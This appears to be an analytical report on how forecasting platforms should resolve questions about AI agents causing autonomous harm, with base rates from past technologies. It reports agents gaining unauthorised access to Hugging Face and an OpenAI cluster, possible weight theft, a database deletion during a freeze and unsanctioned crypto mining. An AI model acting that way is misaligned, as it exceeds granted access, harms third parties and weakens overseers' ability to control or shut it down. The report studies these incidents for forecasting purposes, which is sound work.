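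One could also dispute whether the harm was significant. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Taking a company's credentials and private code still seems significant enough, and attempts also count under the market's terms.

The table gives a reading of the evidence available in early December 2026.

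| Wording | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| An AI independently gains unauthorised access to another computer system | Yes | The victim's and the developer's records match |
| Manifold, access to restricted high-risk systems | Probably not yet | It needs a government finding, and California has only made allegations |
| Manifold, "rogue AI" | Probably yes | The agents' goal went against their instructions |
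| Undirected harm to a third party, of any size | Yes | Hugging Face lost control of private data and credentials |
| The same, with a documented loss of $10 million | No | Nobody has published a loss |

A question that asks for a date is harder to resolve. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's technical report describes earlier trespasses in unrelated work. On 13 May, an agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. A strict resolver could count the use of another person's token as unauthorised access and choose 13 May. If the question asks when somebody reported an AI's unauthorised access, the answer could be 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, or 21 July, when OpenAI identified the models. Whichever date is chosen, the intrusion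 was not the first of its kind to occur, because Anthropic later disclosed a break-in from January.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the intrusion should not have surprised anyone, given expert assessments and the models' results on cyber benchmarks. It treats the model's choice to do so as a separate matter. The distinction matters for forecasting because a model may be able to break into companies for months before any agent does so unasked.

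### What the forecasting platforms did

There is no easily found public record of Metaculus or Manifold resolving an earlier question because of this intrusion. One of them may have done so unnoticed, since the creator of a Manifold market can resolve it without publishing reasons. Until such a record turns up, the verdicts in the table are only predictions of what a resolver would decide.

The intrusion led to at least one new question, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, which is about the possible theft of OpenAI's model weights. On 9 September 2026, its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any weights. If agents had copied a model's weights to computers outside OpenAI's control, the company could no longer be sure of shutting the model down.

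The 7% is not the probability that the agents stole weights. If $T$ is a theft and $C$ is its confirmation before 2027,

$$P(C) = P(T) \times P(C \mid T)$$

If a real theft had a one-in-three chance of coming to light in time, a 7% forecast would imply a 21% chance that a theft occurred. If OpenAI would almost certainly have found and disclosed a theft, the same forecast would imply a chance only slightly above 7%. Forecasters who agree on 7% could therefore disagree a great deal about how likely it is that the agents stole anything.

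The independent investigation can't settle the matter, because it only covered the period up to 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Those agents ran on a different unreleased model, and OpenAI describes their activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if they turned out to have copied weights, the resolver would still have to decide whether they belonged to the "swarm" in the question's title.

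## When the cause is disputed: attribution, resolvers and annulled questions

In the Hugging Face case, two companies compared their records and outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. Most incidents produce far less evidence. The resolver may have only a short company statement and still has to decide whether an AI agent caused the harm.

### Five claims in one attribution

The claim that an agent caused $10 million of damage contains five smaller claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

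| Claim | How it can fail | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurred | The victim restored everything from a backup, or exaggerated | The victim's system records and accounts |
| Software caused it | A person or a hardware fault did | Network and hardware logs |
| The software was an AI agent | It was an ordinary program, or a model that only drafted code for a person | Records of which account issued each command, matched to the model's output |
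| No person directed the act | Someone asked for it or approved it | The full prompts and the approval records |
| The loss is due to the act | Much of it would have happened anyway | Dated invoices, and figures for normal trading |

Different organisations usually hold the records of the damage and the records of what the agent did. A hospital can prove that its booking system was down for a day, but not that an agent at its software supplier caused the outage.

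### The outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a network fault at the aviation agency grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Faulty software or network equipment seems to explain most of the harm, and there is no evidence that an AI agent caused any of it.

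Only Microsoft is reported to have ruled out "AI / agents" as a cause. The government and several of the companies said there was no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, but an agent that makes a bad change with valid credentials isn't carrying out a cyberattack. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, which leaves open who or what wrote them.

Microsoft's explanation is the most detailed. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a senior executive, traced the outage to a hidden defect in a software change that the company began rolling out in July. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then traffic rose while server capacity was reduced, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding.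 Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because its laboratories used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. This account explains the outage without an AI agent, but a sceptic could still ask whether "AI / agents" covers the writing of the faulty change or only the outage itself.

Accounts differ even on the date of the outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues put it on 11 November, while Spiker says it started around noon on 12 November.

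The NSA's outage is indirectly connected to AI. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. The NSA said that an internal network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up".

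If Clayton is right, the outage might not have happened without AI. But people decided to install the patches, and the tools that found the flaws did what their users wanted. Calling this autonomous harm would make AI responsible for every accident that follows from accurate information it supplied.

The model question for 2027 should exclude this case more clearly. It requires a loss "that would not have occurred without the agent's act", and finding a flaw is an act. The criteria should add that the agent itself must have issued the command, made the change or sent the payment that did the damage.

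A resolver who relied on headlines could have reached a different answer. On 18 November, the day after the NSA's outage, Mathis (2026) published an article headlined *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* Under a lenient media standard, a trader could cite that headline as a credible report that AI had caused the outages.

### Breaches in Japan

Japanese companies must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The harm is well established, but AI's part in it is mostly inferred. Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The headline of Sim and Teo's *Millions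 of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026) refers to a "surge in AI-powered cyberattacks" without any such hedge.

The reporting rule makes this uncertainty hard to avoid. A company can often tell within five days that someone copied its customer records. Identifying the intruder's tools takes longer and may be impossible, because a command can look the same in the victim's logs whether a person typed it or a model generated it. One attack on a cloud provider can also affect many of its customers, so there can be more reports than attacks.

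Some cases have better evidence. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) finds that AI helps hackers work on a larger scale but that old systems and weak security are still central. The three cases show that hackers use AI against Japanese targets, but not how many of the 830 reports involved it.

Even if AI involvement were proven, these breaches would probably count as misuse rather than autonomous harm, because hackers seem to have chosen the targets. But it is also an assumption that hackers chose them. Hugging Face, too, suspected at first that a person was behind its intrusion.

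### Code that an AI may have written

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. A trader on Manifold's market about a $1 billion AI incident suggested, without offering evidence, that one "may have already happened" if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug. The market's creator replied that if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, it would be hard to blame the AI fully. The creator added that many programmers use smart autocomplete and nobody blames it for their bugs.

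That rule is sensible when the person has actually read the code, but less convincing when they approved thousands of lines in a minute. The company's records could help distinguish these cases, because they usually show who submitted the change, who approved it and how long the approval took, but outsiders rarely see them.

The model question excludes an act that a person specifically reviewed and approved. So an outage like CrowdStrike's would qualify only if an agent had released the update without such approval, no matter how much of the code a model had written.

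### Who holds the evidence

The company that runs an agent usually holds the logs, and it often has the most to lose if they show that the agent was at fault. Lamanna, who explained Microsoft's outage, is the executive in charge of its Copilot assistant and agents. His explanation may be true, but customers can't check it. When Associated Press reporters asked for more information, Microsoft had nothing further to share immediately and the other companies did not comment, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

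A company may also prefer to blame a rogue agent if the alternative is to admit that its managers ignored warnings, which is what Brinsa meant by a corporate alibi. A resolver should therefore be wary of any account that suits the company, whether it blames an agent or denies that one was responsible.

An outside auditor would start from the command that did the damage and trace it back to the account that issued it. This is quick if the company gives each agent its own account. If the agent was using an engineer's login, the logs will show the engineer's name, and the auditor will have to match the command to something the model produced at the same moment. The auditor would then read the prompt and everything else the model had seen by then. If nobody had asked for the act or approved it, the only remaining question is the size of the loss.

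Attribution depends on the records surviving. Companies delete old logs to save on storage, and an agent with enough access can alter them. Copies held by someone else, such as a cloud provider or the model's developer, are better evidence because neither the operator nor its agent can easily edit them.

### Who decides

Forecasting platforms give the final decision to different people.

| Platform | Who decides | How to challenge the answer | If the answer stays unclear |
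|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators, or a named council for a few important questions | Alert the administrators, who can re-resolve a question | Ambiguous or annulled, with no scores |
| Manifold | The market's creator, with moderators as a backstop | Ask the moderators to step in | A cancelled market, or a percentage |
| Polymarket | Whoever proposes an answer, unless others dispute it twice | Post a bond, typically $750, within two hours | Whatever the market's own rules specify |

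Metaculus tries to follow the written criteria even when they are awkward. Administrators may clarify an open question, but they avoid changes that would hurt people who have already forecast. They also demand stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about unclear criteria after the question has closed. Under Metaculus' competition rules, a correction made after a tournament's winners are announced doesn't normally change the prizes.

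A question about a first event can be annulled if the event happened before the question opened. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so, but the question's writer didn't know, and the question resolved Ambiguous. The same could have happened to a question opened in spring 2026 about the first unauthorised access, because Anthropic's break-in that January went undisclosed for months. The model question avoids this problem because it asks about any qualifying event in 2027, not the first one ever.

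Manifold relies more on market creators. *Guidance for running a market* says they should clarify criteria that are vague or outdated by events, and should not exploit technicalities in their own markets. Moderators can resolve an abandoned market when the answer is obvious. The site used to be more permissive, and an old version of its FAQ said that "Nothing" happens after an incorrect resolution.

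Traders can exploit the cancellation of a market over an unclear case, even though cancelling seems the fairest response because everyone gets their stake back. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion started by dreev, one participant describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity, says nothing and buys whichever side pays more. If the creator rules against that side, the bettor demands a cancellation.

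Suppose Yes shares cost 0.10 and the true chance of a Yes ruling is 8%. Buying one loses 0.02 on average. If half of the No rulings end in a refund instead, the expected profit is

$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.92 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 - 0.10 = 0.026$$

A bad bet has become a good one, and the market price will rise even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, settles questions through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and the answer becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, holders of UMA's digital token vote after a debate of 24 to 48 hours. The whole process takes four to six days. Over one 12-month period, only 0.21% of Polymarket's markets reached a vote.

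Two hours is very short for an incident involving agents, though it may be enough for an election result. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after the victim's first announcement, so even a full dispute might have ended before the most important fact was public.

Polymarket can also publish a clarification during a dispute. It asks voters in its rules to consider the clarification, but people generally expect voters to follow it, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*. In a well-known dispute over a market about a conversation between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of voters switched sides after Polymarket issued a clarification. The odds flipped and the market resolved No, so traders who wanted to predict the vote had to predict Polymarket's opinion first.

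Contracts on Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, have their own detailed rules. A comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that the more precisely a writer defines an event, the more the definition may differ from the headline, and gives the example of a Kalshi market on whether student loan debt would be forgiven. Markets can also disagree with each other, even with real money and written rules. *It's Not on the House*, a note on ambiguous contracts by the law firm Steptoe, discusses a case in which Kalshi and Polymarket resolved the same event differently.

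### Rob Toews grades himself

At the end of 2024, Rob Toews of the investment firm Radical Ventures published ten predictions about AI in Forbes. The tenth was that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident. According to the text reproduced in Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, an AI would most likely secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during a test, and people would probably catch it before it did any harm.

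A year later, Toews marked the prediction wrong. In the review published by Radical Ventures (2025), he decided that the espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November didn't count, because the hackers had set the model's goals and directed its main actions. He wrote that no AI had yet gone rogue by "formulating and acting on its own goals" against its users' intentions.

Toews seems right to have distinguished misuse from autonomous harm, even though a looser reading would have made his prediction correct. He wasn't lenient with his other predictions either, and marked five of the ten wrong.

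But his standard would be hard for anyone else to apply because it required a great deal of proof about motive, even though it required almost no harm. For example, Replit's agent plainly acted against instructions when it deleted a database during a freeze. But nobody could tell from a log of its commands whether it had formulated a goal of its own, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

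Toews could also judge the prediction only by what was public at the time. The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining became widely known in March 2026. If the mining happened before 2026, the prediction he marked wrong may have been correct.

### When people forecast the resolver

Unusually, the creator of the Manifold market on Toews's prediction promised to accept Toews's own verdict, even if everyone else disagreed. In October 2025 the market's probability was 40%, with 18 traders. One of them wrote that they would gladly bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and someone else were the judge, because they had found many of Toews's earlier verdicts questionable.

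Let $E$ be an incident that meets strict criteria, $a$ the chance that Toews answers Yes if $E$ happens, and $b$ the chance that he answers Yes if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{Yes}) = P(E) \times a + (1 - P(E)) \times b$$

If $P(E)$ is 20% and $a$ is 90%, a price of 40% implies that $b$ is 27.5%. More than half of the price would then reflect expected leniency from Toews rather than anything an AI might do, and traders who bet on that leniency lost.

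The same trader then wrote a stricter market. For incidents blamed on misaligned agents, it required unambiguous proof that the AI had acted "maliciously and intentionally". In May 2025, traders on Manifold still gave a 47% chance of a serious incident of this kind by the end of the year. Either they expected agents to behave much worse than the market's creator expected, or they didn't believe the creator would be so strict. The price is consistent with both explanations. Another trader suggested starting such questions with "Will I believe that...", which would make clear that people were predicting the creator's judgment.

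Probabilities on similar questions can seem inconsistent for the same reason. In October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026. In May 2026, traders in another Manifold market also gave 25%, but for a loss-of-control incident in 2026 with only $100 million in losses. The smaller loss should be more likely, but the prices are seven months apart and the $1 billion market accepts some disasters that a person ordered, so neither price is clearly wrong. A forecaster who wanted a single figure for 2026 would have to guess how much of the mismatch came from the wording and how much from the two resolvers.

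Strict resolvers set a high burden of proof, which Metaculus acknowledges favours No. It allows such questions if there is a clear way to reach either answer. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens but that nobody can prove, the question resolves No and the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64 instead of 0.04. After a few results like this, sensible forecasters will lower their probabilities. Their scores will improve, but a regulator who mistakes a 10% chance of proven harm for the chance of any harm will underprepare.

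### Expert panels

Metaculus already appoints Resolution Councils, made up of one or more people named in the criteria, for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relies on a hypothetical council of this kind to resolve many questions that have no resolution source. Some questions still seemed too hard to resolve, such as how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list describes the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions as "fairly arbitrary".

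Panels are good at deciding what words mean, but they can't find out what an agent did if the operator won't release the logs. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an affordable dish of cultured meat by the end of 2021. To settle it, the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what counted as a restaurant and as regular sales. An arbiter could decide in the same way whether careless approval counts as human direction.

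Adding members to a panel of resolvers helps only if they have separate evidence. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three rely on the same company statement, they will tend to be wrong together, and the majority will be little more accurate than one expert.

The voting procedure can also decide the answer. Suppose three experts must judge whether the software was an agent, whether it acted without human direction, and whether the loss was large enough. If each expert doubts a different one of these claims, every claim passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes claim by claim will answer Yes even though all three experts think the answer is No. The panel should vote on the whole question and publish each member's view of the separate claims, so that forecasters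 can see which claims are in doubt.

### Graded answers and paired questions

A resolver who is 60% sure could resolve the question at 60%. Manifold allows this, but Metaculus has no such option for yes/no questions. The Brier score still works if the outcome $o$ is 0.6 instead of 0 or 1, and forecasters do best by forecasting the resolution value they expect on average. Traders on the $1 billion market asked for partial resolutions because a cancellation would take back profits they had already made. The market's creator was willing to consider 50% for an unclear case but thought anything finer would be too subjective.

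Grades work better for a question about one disputed incident than for a question about a whole year. If three unrelated incidents each have a 30% chance of qualifying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A resolver who grades only the strongest case would answer 30%, so the criteria have to specify which method applies. Grades are also awkward for questions that ask for a date, because an incident that is 60% likely to count doesn't settle when the first qualifying incident occurred.

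When a market's creator disappears, dreev suggests settling the market at a fair estimate of the chance that the creator would have answered Yes. The market price could serve as that estimate, but traders could manipulate it, so dreev prefers the price from before anyone knew the creator had gone, or a panel of moderators who can overrule the price. These methods are reasonable for closing an abandoned market but would be poor for deciding what an agent did, because they score the crowd's forecasts against its own opinion.

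Two questions can separate the harm from its cause. The first could be whether an incident in 2027 will cause $10 million of third-party loss on systems that an AI agent had permission to change. The second would be whether, if such an incident happens, investigators will find that the agent chose the harmful act. If forecasters give the first 30% and the second 40%, the chance of both is 12%. A forecaster who predicts the incident but misjudges what investigators will find still gets credit on the first question.

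The harm question has to be narrow. If it covered every expensive software failure, the outages of November 2026 alone would probably have been enough for a Yes, and the forecast would have been close to 100% every year. The drawback of pairing it with a question about the agent's role is that the second question is annulled if there is no harm, so forecasters may wait years to learn how well they predict the agent's role.

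### A fixed list of deciding bodies

The model question lists whose findings count. Forecasters can read the list beforehand, so the resolver's own opinion matters less. On Metaculus, the writer would need to state that the list is exclusive, because administrators assume by default that a question is about the true answer and treat the named source as a way of finding it. They can also replace a source that has stopped working.

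The bodies on the list may also avoid plain language. Metaculus' checklist for approving questions gives, as an example of a poor question, whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei, because people under pressure tend to choose vague or softened words. An AI company's lawyers will probably prefer "unexpected behaviour" to "our agent chose to do this". The criteria should therefore depend on facts, such as which account issued the command and what the prompt requested, rather than on a particular word such as "autonomous".

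Two bodies on the list can also disagree. The NSA's phrase "routine maintenance" and Clayton's account of the PHP patches are compatible, but a determined trader could argue that they conflict. Ranking the bodies would prevent that. An investigator who has read the logs should outrank the operator, and a later finding should replace an earlier one if it comes before the evidence deadline.

For the model question, the best arrangement is probably a ranked list of bodies, with a panel of three people, named before forecasting begins, as a backup. If the listed bodies contradict each other or leave one of the five claims open, the panel would vote on the whole question by 31 July 2028, using only acceptable evidence published by 30 June. A lack of evidence would mean No. The platform would annul the question only if the facts were clear and the criteria still gave no answer.

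## Base rates from earlier technologies: how long the first confirmed harm took

A base rate measures how often, or how soon, comparable events have happened. AI agents are too new to have a long record of their own, but cars, aeroplanes, robots and ransomware each had a first confirmed victim. Two intervals in those histories matter for the 2027 question. The first is the time from a technology's first public use to its first harm. The second is the confirmation lag, measured here from the harm to an official finding that the technology played a part in it.

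### Eight first harms

The harm in each row is a death, except for the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. The official finding is the outcome of an inquest, a trial or a completed investigation. The ransomware lags start on the day of the attack, because the date of the patient's death isn't public.

| Technology | First public use | First harm | Official finding | Years to harm | Months to finding |
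|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railway | September 1830 | Huskisson, September 1830 | Inquest, September 1830 | 0 | Under 1 |
| Motor car | July 1886 | Driscoll, August 1896 | Inquest, August 1896 | 10 | Under 1 |
| Aeroplane | October 1906 | Selfridge, September 1908 | Army report, February 1909 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Industrial robot | 1961 | Williams, January 1979 | Jury, August 1983 | 18 | 55 |
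| Internet | January 1983 | Morris worm, November 1988 | Jury, January 1990 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Self-driving test car | 2009 | Herzberg, March 2018 | Safety board, November 2019 | 9 | 20 |
| Driver assistance (Tesla Autopilot) | October 2015 | Florida driver, May 2016 | Safety board, September 2017 | 0.6 | 16 |
| Ransomware | December 1989 | London patient, 2024 | Hospital trust, June 2025 | 34 | 13 at most |

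The median time to harm is about 7 years, and the median confirmation lag is about 14 months.

Almost every row involves a choice, such as which event to count as the technology's start. The railway's lag is zero because William Huskisson, a member of parliament, died on the day the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. The Gazette's *The opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* describes a procession of eight trains. During a stop, Huskisson got down onto the track and the locomotive Rocket hit him. Fyfe, in *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*, considers this line the effective beginning of the modern railway era. But the Stockton and Darlington Railway had opened five years earlier, and steam engines had already killed people on colliery lines.

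Two deaths could count as the car's first confirmed harm. Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* names Bridget Driscoll, a pedestrian hit at 4 miles an hour during demonstration rides in London. The same entry mentions Mary Ward, who fell from a steam-powered carriage in 1869, and calls her the first person to die from riding in a car. If Ward's death is used, the clock should also start with the first steam carriages, around 1801, which lengthens the lag from 10 years to 68.

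Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) identifies the crash that killed Thomas Selfridge, Orville Wright's passenger, as the first fatal accident in a powered, heavier-than-air aircraft. A propeller blade had broken, and army officers examined the wreck the next morning. Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation* (2018) dates their report to five months after the crash. Nobody disputes that Selfridge was the first victim, but the starting date is less certain. The table counts from Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight before a crowd in Paris. Counting from the Wrights' flight in December 1903, which only a handful of people saw, would make the lag nearly five years.

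Robert Williams died at a Ford casting plant. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) reports that workers thought a one-ton robot was retrieving parts too slowly, so Williams climbed into the storage rack to help, and the robot kept moving and hit him in the head. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a jury took two and a half hours to order the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million, but the case had taken more than four years to reach that point. The museum dates the death to 25 January, while a Michigan appeals court opinion by Sullivan gives 26 January.

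The Morris worm is the only case in the table that can be compared with a dollar threshold. The US Congress's auditors estimated its damage at between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be much use to a resolver applying a $10 million threshold.

The table omits two well-known cases. The first is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems with some centrifuges, but Stuxnet was a secret weapon and so had no first public use from which to measure the delay. In the second case, UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without an operator's command. The report didn't establish that a drone operating in that mode had killed anyone, so the case has no confirmed harm.

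### How far the medians move

Replacing the disputed victims with alternatives changes the result little. Officials have not found the technology at fault in two of the alternative cases, a Chinese driver who died in January 2016 and a patient who died in Düsseldorf in 2020, so the calculation treats their confirmation lags as longer than all the others.

| Change to the table | Median years to harm | Median months to finding |
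|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 |
| Ward instead of Driscoll | 7 | 14 |
| The driver in China instead of the one in Florida | 7 | 14 |
| The Düsseldorf patient instead of the London one | 7 | 15 |
| All three of these | 7 | 17 |
| Internet clock starts when Morris released the worm | 5 | 14 |
| Self-driving clock starts with Uber's passenger trials | 4 | 14 |
| Both of these clock changes | 2 | 14 |
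| Preliminary reports on the two car crashes count as findings | 7 | 4 |

The median is the same whether we count the car as taking 10 years or 68 to cause its first confirmed harm. The choice of starting dates matters much more. Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009, but the car that killed Elaine Herzberg belonged to Uber, which only started carrying passengers in its test cars in September 2016. Both starting dates are reasonable. Using 2016 instead of 2009, and also changing the internet's starting date, cuts the median from 7 years to 2.

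How long confirmation takes depends on the standard of proof. Safety investigators published preliminary reports on both car crashes within three months, and those reports established that the automated systems had been on. A forecasting question would have resolved more than a year earlier if preliminary reports had counted as confirmation than if a finding of probable cause had been required.

The kind of evidence needed also seems to affect how long confirmation takes. The inquests into the railway and car deaths needed little more than eyewitnesses, and the aeroplane's broken propeller was in the wreckage. The cases since 1988 depended on computer records, expert reconstruction or medical judgement, and each took about a year or longer to confirm. Confirming harm by an AI agent will usually require the same kinds of evidence as these later cases.

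### Ransomware deaths and the problem of causation

On 10 September 2020, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays) brought down the computers of Düsseldorf University Hospital, which stopped accepting emergency patients. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a summary by a cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that an ambulance had to take a woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and that she died shortly after arriving. The diversion delayed her treatment by an hour, according to TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. The attackers had apparently meant to hit somebody else, and they sent a key to unlock the server after police told them of the mistake.

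Hackett (2020) reported on 18 September that German authorities had opened a negligent homicide investigation into what looked like the first death from a cyberattack. Five days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Documented Death from a Ransomware Attack* (2020), "I think this is the first documented case". An executive at CrowdStrike made a similar comment to TechTarget.

By 13 November, prosecutors had closed the homicide investigation because they could not establish that the ransomware attack caused the patient's death. Schneier (2020), in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, quotes a Wired interview with the prosecutor, Hartmann. His team had consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute. Hartmann concluded that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" because the patient was so ill when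 the ambulance collected her that she would have died at any hospital.

A forecasting question that accepted credible media reports could have resolved Yes in September and turned out to be wrong by November. The reports accurately described the attack, the diversion and the death, but neither they nor any further coverage could have established what would have happened without the attack.

The legal test wasn't especially strict either. Urban, another expert in the Wired article, said that prosecutors only have to prove that someone died earlier because of the hack, "even if it's only a few hours". A question about deaths caused by AI agents should copy this wording. Otherwise, a resolver might refuse to count the deaths of patients who were already seriously ill, who are the most likely to die when a hospital's systems fail.

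A cyberattack on 3 June 2024 hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and delayed more than 11,000 appointments (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). A year later, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its statement mentioned "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result (reproduced in HSJ, 2025). Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

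A contributing factor is a weaker finding than the one Hartmann was looking for. The trust did not publicly claim that the patient would have lived, or lived longer, if the result had arrived on time. The London death would therefore count if the forecast question asks whether a cyberattack contributed to harm, but it might not count if the question asks whether the attack changed the outcome. The trust part-owns Synnovis, which gives it a reason to play down the harm, though a hospital might also prefer to blame hackers for a delay rather than its own staff.

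Harm was probably first confirmed after the 2024 London attack because hospitals and other services in the area reviewed harm to patients. By January 2025, doctors had recorded two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and 120 of minor harm. After a similar attack in 2021, Irish health executives said they had no figures for specific harms, although scores of patients had their treatment for cancer and other serious conditions postponed. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over her baby's death, alleging that a ransomware attack in 2019 had kept doctors from seeing that the child was in distress. The hospital settled, which removed one chance of an official finding. If her account was right, the first death came five years before the London attack.

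### Driver assistance and the death nobody knew about

Tesla released Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises, in October 2015. In a fatal crash on 7 May 2016, a Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway. Tesla announced the crash on 30 June and called it the first known death with Autopilot switched on.

But Gao Yaning, aged 23, had already died on 20 January, when his father's Model S hit the back of a road-sweeping truck in the Chinese province of Hebei. Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot* explains why almost nobody had heard of the crash. The police blamed Gao, and although his father sued in July, he only went public in September, nearly eight months after the crash. By then the Florida driver was established as the first victim.

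Tesla said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot had been on, because the wrecked car couldn't transmit its logs (Fortune, 2016). The family had dashcam video of the car staying centred in its lane and never slowing down, and their lawyer told the court that its speed had stayed constant for eight minutes. This suggested that Autopilot was on, but an inattentive driver using ordinary cruise control could have driven in a similar way.

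A memory card in the car held better evidence. By early 2018, Tesla's US headquarters had handed over a document decoding the card's data, and the family's lawyer said it showed that Autopilot was on. CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver* described this as an admission by the company, but the source was a lawyer quoted in Chinese media, and according to Yicai Global, the original report didn't specify which side the lawyer represented. CGTN also wrongly placed the Florida crash in California. Tesla told Jalopnik that a court-ordered appraisal of the data was unfinished and that the company had no reason to believe Autopilot had "ever functioned other than as designed", which doesn't answer whether the system was on.

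Gao was therefore probably the first person to die in a car using Autopilot, but a careful resolver in early 2018 would still have had to give the Florida date. The company that made the system decoded the data itself, two years after the crash, during a lawsuit brought by Gao's father. Without that lawsuit, the card might never have been read.

The Florida case was much easier because two US agencies could demand the data, though each was answering a different question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its inquiry on 28 June 2016. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) confirms that Autopilot was on and that the agency closed the case after finding no defect in the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) learned of the circumstances only through that inquiry. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control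 Systems* blames the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods. NTSB adopted the full report on 12 September 2017.

A resolver relying on NHTSA's report could have concluded that the technology had worked properly and caused no harm, but eight months later another agency officially found that its design was partly responsible. Neither agency was wrong, because a system can work as intended and still contribute to a death. A question about AI agents needs to specify whether such cases count.

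Courts took far longer to hold Tesla responsible for a death involving Autopilot. Tesla won the first lawsuit over such a death to reach trial, according to Nayak (2023), *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*. On 1 August 2025, a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against the company, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). That case concerned a 2019 crash, and a judge upheld the verdict after Tesla tried to overturn it, according to S&P Global's *US federal judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla*. If a forecasting question had required a jury to hold the manufacturer responsible, the first confirmed death would have come nearly ten years after Autopilot's release, and the victim would have been neither Gao nor the driver in Florida.

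### Which technologies are comparable

Forecasters compare a new case with a set of past cases, called its reference class. They have no neutral way to choose that set. An AI agent is software, like the Morris worm, but it also acts under loose human supervision, like Autopilot, and can replace workers, like a robot.

The software cases in this table were no faster than the purely mechanical ones. The median time to the first confirmed harm is 6 years for the railway, car, aeroplane and robot, and 7 years for the four software cases. If we exclude ransomware and the Morris worm because people released both on purpose, the median for the remaining six cases is about 5 years. With so few cases, these differences mean very little.

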